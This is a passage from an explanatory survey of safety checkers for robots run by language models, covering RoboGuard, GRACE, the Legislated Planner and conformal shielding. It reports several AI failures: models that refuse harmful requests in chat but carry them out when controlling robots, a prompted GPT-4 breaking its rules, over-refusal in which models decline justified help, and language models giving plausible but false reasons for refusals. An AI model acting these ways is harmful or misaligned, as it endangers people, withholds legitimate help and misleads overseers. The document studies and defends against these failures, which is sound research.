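When GPT-4 had to keep track of the rules by itself on the Spot robot, it never obeyed them all if there were more than five. Current models would probably do better. Yang and colleagues also gave the robot three tasks that were impossible without breaking a rule. Safety Chip stopped the robot in time, while GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt went ahead and broke them.

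### RoboGuard: working out what a general rule means here

Safety Chip needs a person to write rules about particular objects and places. A designer is more likely to start with a general rule such as "do not harm anyone", which doesn't mention a hammer on a workbench or a person in a corridor.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, use a second language model to fill this gap. In the first of two stages, their system, RoboGuard, gives this model the general rules, a list of the robot's functions and a map of nearby objects and regions. The model reasons through each rule in turn and writes linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas for the current surroundings. It never receives the user's instructions, so a user cannot use them to make it weaken a rule.

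In the second stage, conventional software converts the planning model's proposal into a sequence of symbols and uses an automaton to check the sequence against the formulas. If the plan satisfies them, the robot can carry it out. Otherwise, the software replaces the plan with the safety requirements.

RoboGuard updates the formulas as the robot explores. In one physical test, the map contained no people at first, so the robot could drive around freely. After the robot detected a person, RoboGuard generated a formula that prevented it from driving into them.

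Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always returns a plan that satisfies the formulas, whatever the planning model proposes. The proof does not cover the first stage, so the robot's safety still depends on whether the formulas and the map are correct.

In tests with instructions designed to provoke harmful behaviour, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that went ahead from 92.3% to 2.3% in simulation and from 100% to 0% on a physical wheeled robot. The remaining failures came from missing or inadequate formulas, for example when the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of simulated buildings, removing step-by-step reasoning from the first stage raised the share of unsafe plans that got through from 4.3% to 12.8%.

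The robot also completed all ten of its safe tasks with RoboGuard running. These tasks involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, so they were unlikely to come close to breaking a rule. A better test of whether RoboGuard blocks too much would include legitimate tasks that look risky, such as bringing someone a hammer to hang a picture.

An expert checks every Safety Chip formula, which takes time and limits the robot to situations the rules mention. RoboGuard adapts to a new building by itself, but nobody reads its formulas before the robot relies on them.

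Later checkers use other formats for their rules. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes one that runs safety rules as program code. On long tasks with rules about timing, robots without a checker produced safe plans 10% of the time on average, and adding this one more than tripled that rate. *LabGuard* (2026) converts written laboratory rules into monitors that can, for example, block a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with bleach.

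### GRACE: separating what is allowed from what is useful

Safety Chip and RoboGuard apply rules that someone has already settled on. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, also want the system to weigh conflicting reasons and to learn from criticism. Their design, GRACE, has three parts:

- **The moral module** uses defeasible rules, each linking a fact to the kind of action it supports, to work out which types of action are permitted.
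- **The decision-making module** contains the original AI system, such as a language model. It chooses the most useful action of a permitted type.
- **The guard** checks the chosen action before it happens. If the action does not fit a permitted type, the guard blocks it and asks for another.

A moral advisor, who could be one person or a committee, reviews the system's behaviour. When something goes wrong, the advisor states what the system should have done and why, and the moral module adds a rule.

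Jahn and colleagues demonstrate GRACE on an imagined therapy chatbot, not on a robot. The chatbot starts with two rules, to protect private information and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to a park and will hurt themselves. The location is private, so the moral module permits only actions that protect it, and the chatbot does nothing. The advisor objects that the chatbot should have reported the danger. The moral module then adds a rule about reporting foreseeable harm and gives it priority over privacy.

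In a second message, the patient also asks the chatbot not to intervene. The rule about reporting harm now conflicts with the rule about following the patient's wishes, and neither has priority over the other. The moral module therefore permits either course and leaves the choice to the decision-making module. If that module decides to call for help, the guard can still check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

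The example shows how a person could find and correct a faulty rule, but it also shows two weaknesses. The chatbot learns the rule about harm only after failing a patient, so its designers would need to work through many such cases before anyone used it. The neural network also makes the most serious decision, and its reasoning is the hardest to inspect. The advisor could add the missing priority, but would first have to notice that it is missing.

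GRACE has two early implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. Its developers have not yet measured how much the checks slow a system down, how reliably the system follows its norms, or how well it learns from real advisors. A robot would add a difficulty, because its guard would have to determine whether a particular arm movement counts as "respecting Ben's property".

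### A neural network that scores ethical risk

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, propose a much simpler and faster check for robot arms. A small language model, DistilBERT, reads a description of the task and estimates the probability *p* that it is unethical. The software then calculates a risk score:

risk = 0.6 × *p* + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

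Uncertainty is 1 minus the larger of the model's two probabilities, and variance measures how far apart the two are. If the score reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task.

With only two possible answers, all three terms in the formula depend on *p*, and the score rises whenever *p* rises. Comparing the score with a threshold therefore gives the same decisions as comparing *p* with a suitably chosen threshold, even though the formula appears to weigh three kinds of evidence. The system contains no norm about property, privacy or injury that a person could read or edit, so it is close to a purely neural filter.

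The researchers trained the model on ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. On 2,782 held-out descriptions, the model gave these results:

| Correct label | Model's answer: acceptable | Model's answer: unacceptable | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,173 | 324 | 22% |
| Unacceptable | 419 | 866 | 33% |

Overall, 73% of the model's answers were correct, while a program that always answered "acceptable" would have scored 54%. During training, the model's error on held-out examples rose from about 0.55 to 1.75 on the researchers' measure, a sign that it was memorising its training data.

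The robot part of the evaluation used written descriptions of simulated tasks, with no physical arm. The researchers report that tasks with possible physical harm received high scores. These tests show that a small model can sort sentences about behaviour moderately well, but not that the governor makes a robot arm safer. A description such as "hand the cup to the patient" also doesn't specify whether the cup contains boiling water. The researchers acknowledge that the governor assesses the intention behind a task and leaves physical hazards to other safety systems.

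### Giving a reason for the refusal

If a robot just says no to Ana, she will be annoyed and won't know whether to ask Ben, wait or pick another mug. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that a machine should always give reasons for refusing and that people should be able to dispute them. The Nao robot met this standard when it said that support was missing, because the person could then offer to catch it.

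Some designers would leave the explanation to a language model. Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek (2024), in *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection*, tested how well such explanations suit people. They wrote eight scenes in which someone asks a robot to do something inappropriate. In one, a student asks a robot teacher for an answer during an exam. In another, a friend asks the robot to order carrot cake for Robin, who hates it.

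GPT-4 ranked five possible replies to each request. In one, the robot agreed, and in another it refused without giving a reason. In the other three, it refused because of the situation ("Robin hates carrot cake"), its role ("a good friend will not order another friend carrot cake"), or both. Then 100 people each read one scene. They decided whether the robot should comply, chose the most important kind of reason, wrote their own reply for the robot and rated GPT-4's first choice.

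| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Should the robot comply? | 81 people said no, 19 said yes |
| Was GPT-4's reply appropriate? | 80 said yes, 11 were neutral, 9 said no |
| Did the person choose the same kind of reason as GPT-4? | 36 did, 64 did not |

GPT-4 never chose to comply. In seven of the eight scenes, its preferred reply mentioned the robot's role. But when people wrote their own explanations, they cited the situation 32 times and the role 12 times. In the scene about the cake, nine people based the refusal on the situation and nobody mentioned what a good friend would do. In the scene where a colleague asks the robot to give its supervisor more work, several people preferred to avoid a direct refusal, for example by suggesting that the colleague wait until the supervisor was there.

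People who agreed with the refusal rated GPT-4's reply 4.21 out of 5 on average, while those who disagreed rated it 3.37. Whether they would have given the same reason made little or no difference to their ratings.

If people accept almost any relevant reason for a refusal, they may not notice when a robot gives a false one. A language model can produce a plausible explanation unrelated to why the software blocked the action. A symbolic checker can avoid this by passing the violated rule to the language model, which then only has to phrase it. Safety Chip does something similar when it explains a violation to the planning model.

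The study has clear limits. People read about a robot instead of meeting one, GPT-4 chose from prepared sentences, and each scene had only 12 or 13 participants. All eight requests were meant to be inappropriate, so a model that refused everything would have looked just as good.

The tone of a refusal also affects how people judge the robot. Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which 58 people watched videos of a Pepper robot during a board game. A player asked the robot either to give a hint or to look inside an absent player's wallet, and it responded with either a doubtful question or a rebuke. People found the rebuke too harsh a response to the hint request, and it made them like the robot less. They found the question somewhat too mild a response to the wallet request, though the evidence for this was weaker.

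Robots can also be persuasive when they object. In earlier experiments that Briggs and colleagues review, people told a robot to knock down towers of cans, including one it had just finished building. When the robot protested about that tower, nearly everyone who still had other towers left moved on to one of them, and a third to a half of the participants ended the task without making the robot obey. A hidden person controlled the robot, so the experiments did not test whether a robot can recognise a bad command. They suggest that many people would also defer to a mistaken refusal.

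### Refusing too little and refusing too much

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) provides strong evidence that robots controlled by language models need a separate checker, even though modern models already refuse many harmful requests. When models answered in text, they refused 73% of harmful requests from a user and 84% when the text described a robot. When they controlled a simulated robot, they refused only 18–25%, depending on the control method.

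A physical robot gave almost the same result, with refusals in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 76% and 100% of the requests in text, but neither refused any requests in its physical trials. The models had the same list of objects in text as in simulation, so missing information does not explain the difference.

Ravichandran and colleagues got a very different result with an older model, GPT-4o. Their planner refused almost 99% of harmful requests that users made openly, even without RoboGuard. One likely reason is that many of their requests were blatantly violent, while the newer study included requests involving household objects such as a toaster. A model's training may therefore protect people much better from obvious abuse of a robot than from a dangerous kitchen task.

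There is less evidence about robots that refuse too much. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026) studied this problem in chat. It tested 18 model configurations with requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority, or subject to a justified exception. The models discussed the reason for breaking the rule in 57.5% of cases but declined to help regardless. A household robot that behaved the same way might refuse to enter Ben's room without knocking even if it heard him fall.

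Checkers can also stop acceptable behaviour, as the robot-arm governor's false alarms and Safety Chip's mistranslated rules show. To measure both kinds of error, a test needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *SayDo* (2026) includes harmless versions of its tasks, hazards not mentioned in the instruction, and safe alternatives the robot could choose.

Wrongful compliance is often worse than wrongful refusal, because a person can repeat or rephrase a request but cannot undo an injury. This is a good reason for caution with knives and boiling water, but a much weaker one with mugs, where constant refusals would make the robot useless. It does not hold when refusing is itself dangerous. In an example from Briggs and colleagues, a care-home resident asks a robot to follow her because she needs help in her room. They consider it a mistake for the robot to go, because its duty is to stay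 available in the common area. But if it stayed and did nothing, she might get no help, so it could call a member of staff instead.

Asking a question is often better than either error. *CATWAY* (2026) describes a method by which a robot acts, asks or refuses depending on what each mistake would cost. A simple version shows how this could work for a mug that may belong to Ben. Suppose that taking his mug costs 10, wrongly refusing costs 4, and interrupting Ana with a question costs 1. The expected costs are:

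| Chance that the mug is Ben's | Hand it over | Refuse | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 | Hand it over |
| 20% | 2 | 3.2 | 1 | Ask |
| 90% | 9 | 0.4 | 1 | Refuse |

With these penalties, the robot should ask whenever the chance is between 10% and 75%. If the mistake could injure someone and its penalty is 1,000 instead of 10, the robot should ask once the chance of harm passes 0.1%. The method needs probabilities that match how often the robot is right, and someone has to choose the penalties.

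Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that when a request is plainly wrong, a robot that asks for clarification instead of refusing can have a bad influence on both the speaker and bystanders. If Ana told the robot to throw Ben's mug at him, it should refuse without first asking which mug she meant.

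## How much does a symbolic check on behaviour guarantee?

A norm checker's guarantee that a robot obeys its norms is conditional. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the general form: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. A robot with a valid proof can still go wrong if the assumptions are false or the requirements don't capture what people want. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to pick up as much dirt as possible could empty its bag onto the floor and start again, so the requirement should be about how clean the floor is.

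For a robot with a norm checker, the guarantee has four main conditions. The robot complies if:

1. the facts in its description of the world are right,
2. its rules cover everything it might do,
3. its software translates the rules faithfully into limits on physical movement, and
4. the movement has the result that the software predicted.

At worst, the failure rates add up, so if each of the four conditions fails in 1% of tasks, the robot could break a norm in up to 4% of them.

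Formal proofs about robots often cover only the step from facts to decisions. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) prove that the program always believes that nothing bad is happening, written G B ¬bad, where G means "always" and B means "the program believes that". A program's beliefs are the facts in its memory. Proving that nothing bad ever happens, G ¬bad, would require an accurate model of the real world. Their software tries every combination of inputs that the decision-making program could receive, so the result holds whatever the sensors report. They applied the method to search-and-rescue robots, satellites and a car's cruise control, and they state that its guarantees cover a system's decisions but not the effects of those decisions.

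*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a similar proof about autonomous vehicles. It shows that the vehicle's software carries out a plan it has identified as unethical only when it has no ethical plan, and that it then picks the least unethical one. Like RoboGuard's proof, this one could hold even if Ana's robot gave her Ben's mug, because neither proof covers missing or incorrect facts.

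### A cube, a sign and a forbidden cell

Waldner and colleagues measured what happens when such conditions fail. Their system, which Cognizant AI Lab's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026) calls the Legislated Planner, controls a simulated arm that pushes a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine cells, each 13.3 cm wide. The cube starts in an outer cell and has to reach the opposite one, so the direct route always crosses the centre.

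The rules, written in defeasible deontic logic, amount to this:

- The cube must stay out of the centre cell. If it enters anyway, it must leave.
- When a sign turns yellow, the cube must first visit one of two checkpoint cells.
- If the cube has stayed out of the centre, reaching the checkpoint turns the sign green, and the cube may then cross the centre.
- If the cube has already been in the centre, the sign turns red and the robot must stop.

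The robot has a camera image and the position of its own arm, but the simulator does not tell it where the cube is. It chooses each push as follows:

1. The planner proposes a push.
2. A world model, a neural network that has learned to predict the results of actions, predicts the next state of the scene.
3. Probes, like those used on OpenVLA, read the cube's position and the sign's colour from the world model's internal activity.
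4. A logic program applies the rules to these facts.
5. The planner discards the push if it would put the cube in a forbidden place.
6. The arm carries out the first push of the best remaining plan, and the process starts again.

The experiment compared three agents, with 400 runs each. The law-following agent discards illegal pushes. The unconstrained agent ignores the rules. The trade-off agent treats each violation as a penalty equal to half a cell of progress, so it breaks a rule when the shortcut saves enough distance.

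The law-following agent complied in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the unconstrained agent. When the software added a 4 cm safety margin around the cube, compliance rose to 88.7%. With exact information from the simulator instead of the probes' readings, compliance was 93%. Errors in reading or predicting the cube's position therefore lowered compliance by about 28 percentage points, and the margin made up most of that loss. Waldner and colleagues attribute the remaining 7% of runs, in which the agent did not comply even with exact information, to limits of the simulated environment.

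Without the margin, the law-following agent reached its goal in 66.2% of runs, compared with 99.8% for the unconstrained agent. The rate was lower mainly because accidental violations turned the sign red and stopped the robot. In this test, adding the margin raised both success and compliance.

Each verdict from the logic took 16.6 milliseconds, while the planner needed about 12.5 seconds for every push. The agent also responded to changes in the rules' conditions. Among the decisions where it could have moved the cube to the centre, it did so in 7.4% when the centre was off limits and in 53.5% when the sign permitted it.

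### Small errors over many steps

Even a low error rate matters in a long task. Suppose a norm depends on one fact, such as whether a mug is Ben's, and the robot misreads that fact in 2% of steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of reading it correctly in all 30 steps of a task is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Raising that chance to 99% would require an error rate of at most about one step in 3,000. The 55% is not a compliance rate, because a misreading does no harm if the robot is across the room from the mug.

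In practice, errors are rarely independent. If the mug's handle hides Ben's name, the robot may misread the owner at every step until it sees the mug from another side. The table compares independent errors with the opposite extreme, in which an error lasts for the whole task. In both cases, the robot misreads the fact in 2% of steps on average.

| Pattern of errors | Tasks with no misreading | Tasks with no misreading if the robot takes the majority of three readings |
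|---|---|---|
| Independent in every step | 55% | 97% |
| Same error throughout a task, in 2% of tasks | 98% | 98% |

Lasting errors affect fewer tasks, but looking again does not correct them. The robot needs a different source of information, such as another camera angle or an answer from Ben.

Errors can also spread from one fact to another. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) describes a system that uses vision-language models to list the objects in a scene and then determine how they are related. The second step was much harder, and mistakes in the list carried over into it. If Ana's robot overlooks the third mug, it also misses the facts that the mug is clean and belongs to Ben. Comparing related facts may not reveal such an error. In one test in *SkillWrapper*, a robot learned separate predicates for a container being closed and for its lid being off. A blurred image could easily make both predicates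 wrong but consistent with each other.

A robot can protect itself by keeping several possible descriptions of the scene. The method in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* collects the most likely descriptions until their combined probability reaches a threshold θ, then looks for a plan that works for all of them. The true description is certain to be in the collection if

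Σ |estimated probability of a fact − its true value| < θ

where the true value is 1 or 0 and the sum covers all the facts. With θ = 0.9 and an error of 0.02 for each fact, the condition holds for 40 facts (0.8) but not for 50 (1.0). In simulated household tasks, the method raised success from 40% to 87% on the shortest tasks and from 0% to 67% on the longest, compared with trusting a single description. These figures measure completed tasks, not compliance with norms. The method also treats facts as independent unless the planning model links them, which is only an approximation.

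*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to check a robot's actions. This method uses a network's past errors to turn its single answer into a set of possible answers, which should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The robot may take an action only if the action is safe enough for every possibility in the set.

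They tested this in simulation on a small wheeled robot that stood in for an aeroplane following the centre line of a taxiway. A higher chosen probability made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. It also made the sets of possibilities larger, so the robot more often got stuck because no action was safe for all of them. At 95%, the robot was more likely to finish a run than one that relied on a single estimate, but at 99% and above it was less likely to finish.

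The chosen probability holds only if the images used to set up the method resemble those the robot sees later. The check can make the images differ, because a robot that avoids some actions goes to different places and sees different things. Scarbro and colleagues have not yet proved a guarantee for a whole run with imperfect vision.

The proof for a robot with perfect vision allows small risks to add up. If the robot never gets stuck and takes only actions with a risk of at most λ, its chance of reaching an unsafe state within *n* steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value tested, this limit is 96% for 30 steps. The real risk may be far lower, but the proof guarantees almost nothing at that setting over 30 steps.

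### Rules for actions the robot learns later

A rule also fails if it does not apply when it should. In Tan and colleagues' system, `forbid pickUp if ownedBy casey` names one action. Suppose Ben gives Ana's robot a similar rule about his mug, and Ana later teaches the robot to slide things along the counter. The rule doesn't match the new action because its name is different, so the robot may slide Ben's mug over to her.

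*What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) describes a Pepper robot with a similar gap. In each new place, the robot asks a person which of its actions are obligatory, forbidden or permitted there. If the robot later learned a new action, it would have no rule for that action in the places it already knew, unless it went back and asked again.

A rule about states avoids this problem. Ben's rule could be:

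G ¬(has(ana, mug3) ∧ ¬owner-consents(mug3))

The rule is that Ana must never have the mug without its owner's consent. *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* describes how such rules can limit actions. The software compares the current state with the state an action would produce, and rules out the action if it would cause a forbidden change. This check doesn't depend on the action's name, so the rule covers sliding, carrying and throwing.

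The rule still depends on what the robot can sense and predict. The robot needs a way to tell that Ana has the mug, and the operator for the new action has to list that effect. If the operator for sliding lists only that the mug moves to the other end of the counter, the robot will find nothing wrong when it checks the action beforehand. This is a risk with learned operators, whose effects may come from a few examples or a language model's guess. The robot could check again after the action, but by then Ana would already have the mug.

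Rules about states also fit some norms badly. Ben's room looks the same after the robot enters, whether or not it knocked first, so the software would need a predicate that records the past, such as knocked(room).

Another option is to write rules about categories of action. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes a system in which a ban on sharing someone's medical records also covers telling her husband about her prescriptions. The system can infer this because its background knowledge includes the fact that prescriptions are part of medical records. Similarly, a ban on using Ben's things would cover sliding his mug if the robot had classified sliding as a way of using something. A person or program has to make that classification whenever the robot learns an action.

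In a test that covered each type of conflict between two norms, the system answered correctly in all 1,536 artificial conversations. But the test involved only one action, sharing people's likes and dislikes, so it does not show how well the method handles new actions.

When no rule covers an action, the robot needs a default. Olson and colleagues suggest forbidding sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, until someone permits them, and permitting simple ones, such as walking, until someone forbids them. If Ana's robot used the first default for everything, it would have to ask permission after each lesson. A compromise would be to restrict a new action only where an existing norm mentions the object. The robot could then slide the sugar bowl straight away but would have to ask before sliding Ben's mug.

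People may also change the rules while the robot is working. In a second experiment, three steps into each run, Waldner and colleagues required the cube to return to its starting cell and cancelled any permission to be in the centre. The cube was in the centre at the time of the change in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 112 of these it had been there legally until then. Under the duty to leave, the cube was out of the centre by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. It eventually returned to its starting cell in 82% of all runs.

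No advance check could have prevented those 112 violations, because the robot followed the rules in force when it acted. A robot whose rules can change therefore needs instructions for what to do once it is in violation.

### Four readings of one rule

The ban on entering the centre cell sounds exact, but the software needs a definition of "entering". The ban could apply to the cube's centre point or to any part of the cube. It could also apply to the cube's whole path or only to the places where it comes to rest between pushes. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs under all four combinations, counting only violations of this rule:

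| Agent | Any part, whole path | Centre point, whole path | Any part, at rest | Centre point, at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following | 65.5% | 94.8% | 83.3% | 97.8% |
| Trade-off | 44.8% | 55.7% | 49.7% | 68.0% |
| Unconstrained | 11.3% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 35.2% |

The first column uses the definition behind the main results. The law-following agent breaks the rule in about one in three runs under that definition and about one in 45 under the most lenient one, even though its movements are the same in both cases. A compliance figure therefore means little without the definition used to calculate it.

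The researchers did not rerun the experiment with each definition built into the planner, so the table shows differences in scoring, not in behaviour. They recommend that every rule come with the physical definition its drafters had in mind. That would help, but drafters may not foresee all the ways a rule can be read. Waldner and colleagues did not notice how many readings were possible until they built the environment and tried to enforce the rule.

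A new action can bring the problem back. If the arm learned to lift the cube, it could carry the cube high above the centre cell. The probe reads only horizontal position, so the software would treat the cube as inside the cell. A rule against touching Ben's mug raises similar questions if the robot moves a tray with the mug on it or brushes the mug with its elbow.

### When a movement goes wrong

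A correct verdict about a planned movement does not help if the movement turns out differently. In half the pushes, the cube came to rest within 1.9 cm of its predicted position. The average error was 3.1 cm, but one push in ten missed by at least 6.7 cm, half the width of a cell, and one in a hundred by at least 19 cm. These figures combine errors in predicting the push with errors in reading the cube's position, so they do not show which contributed more.

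The 4 cm margin covers typical errors, but there is little room to increase it. When a 9 cm cube passes beside the centre cell through a 13.3 cm cell, the gap between the cube and the centre cell can be at most 4.3 cm, unless the cube sticks out over the edge of the grid. The largest errors are more than four times that. Waldner and colleagues suggest using conformal prediction to handle them, but on a grid this tight the robot might then get stuck as often as the one on the taxiway, so more accurate pushes would probably help more.

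The robot can also break a rule in the middle of a movement that starts and ends legally. Comparing the two "any part" columns in the table shows that in about 18% of runs, the law-following agent's cube touched the centre only during a push, between the planner's observations of the scene. A household robot could make the same mistake by swinging a hot pan over someone's hands on the way from the stove to the sink. To prevent this, the checker has to test the whole path of the arm and whatever it is carrying.

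### What an audit trail adds

When a guarantee fails, a record of the robot's reasoning can show which condition was at fault. Suppose Ben finds his mug broken, although the robot had a norm against moving it. The record might point to any of these causes:

| Condition that failed | Entry in the record | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | The camera software identified the mug as communal, with 60% confidence | Ask a person when confidence is low |
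| Complete rules | The owner was right, but no rule applied to sliding | Rewrite the rule so that it covers states |
| Faithful translation | The rule applied, but the software tested only where the mug would end up | Test the whole path |
| Predicted movement | The planned path avoided the mug, but the measured path did not | Improve the controller or widen the margin |

The developers of a vision-language-action model (VLA) can also record its camera images and movements. They would see that the arm hit the mug but find no entry for an owner or a rule.

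Waldner and colleagues tested such a record in simulation. For every verdict, their system stored the rule that applied, the facts that triggered it and the result. They compared the stored facts with the simulator's. The duty to leave the centre cell took effect 129 times for the law-following agent, but the cube was in the centre in only 61 of those cases. In the other 68 (53%), the robot had to make up for a violation that had not happened. The compliance rate did not reflect this problem because an unnecessary correction breaks no rule.

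A home has no simulator to supply the facts, so someone would have to compare the record with video, a second sensor or the memories of the people present. That takes time, so companies would probably do it only for accidents and a sample of ordinary days.

Wickramarachchi and colleagues propose a design that would record the database queries and limits that justified each plan and the outcome of each attempt, as well as a source and a confidence value for each fact. In their screw-fastening example, the robot stops if the resistance rises too fast, which suggests that the screw has gone in crooked. It then backs the screw out, realigns it and tries again, and calls for help if that fails. After repeated failures, the system might lower the tightening limit from 0.60 to 0.55 newton metres, but an expert would have to approve the change.

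The proposal includes no experiments, but other researchers have tested similar parts separately. Safety Chip checked plans against explicit rules on a physical robot, and Waldner and colleagues kept a record of verdicts in simulation. These results do not show that the combined system would work in a factory or that its records would lead engineers to the right cause.

The confidence values especially need testing, because a planner that ignores doubtful facts uses these values to decide which facts are doubtful. A company could collect the facts its robots had recorded with about 90% confidence and count how many were true. If only 70% were, the robots would be acting on facts they should have checked.

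A record is also limited to what the robot can represent. If the robot has no predicate for ownership, its record of the broken mug will describe the grasp, the path and the fall but not the owner, so Ben will have to point out that the mug was his. Engineers could then add the predicate and a rule that uses it, much as GRACE's moral advisor adds a missing reason after a failure.
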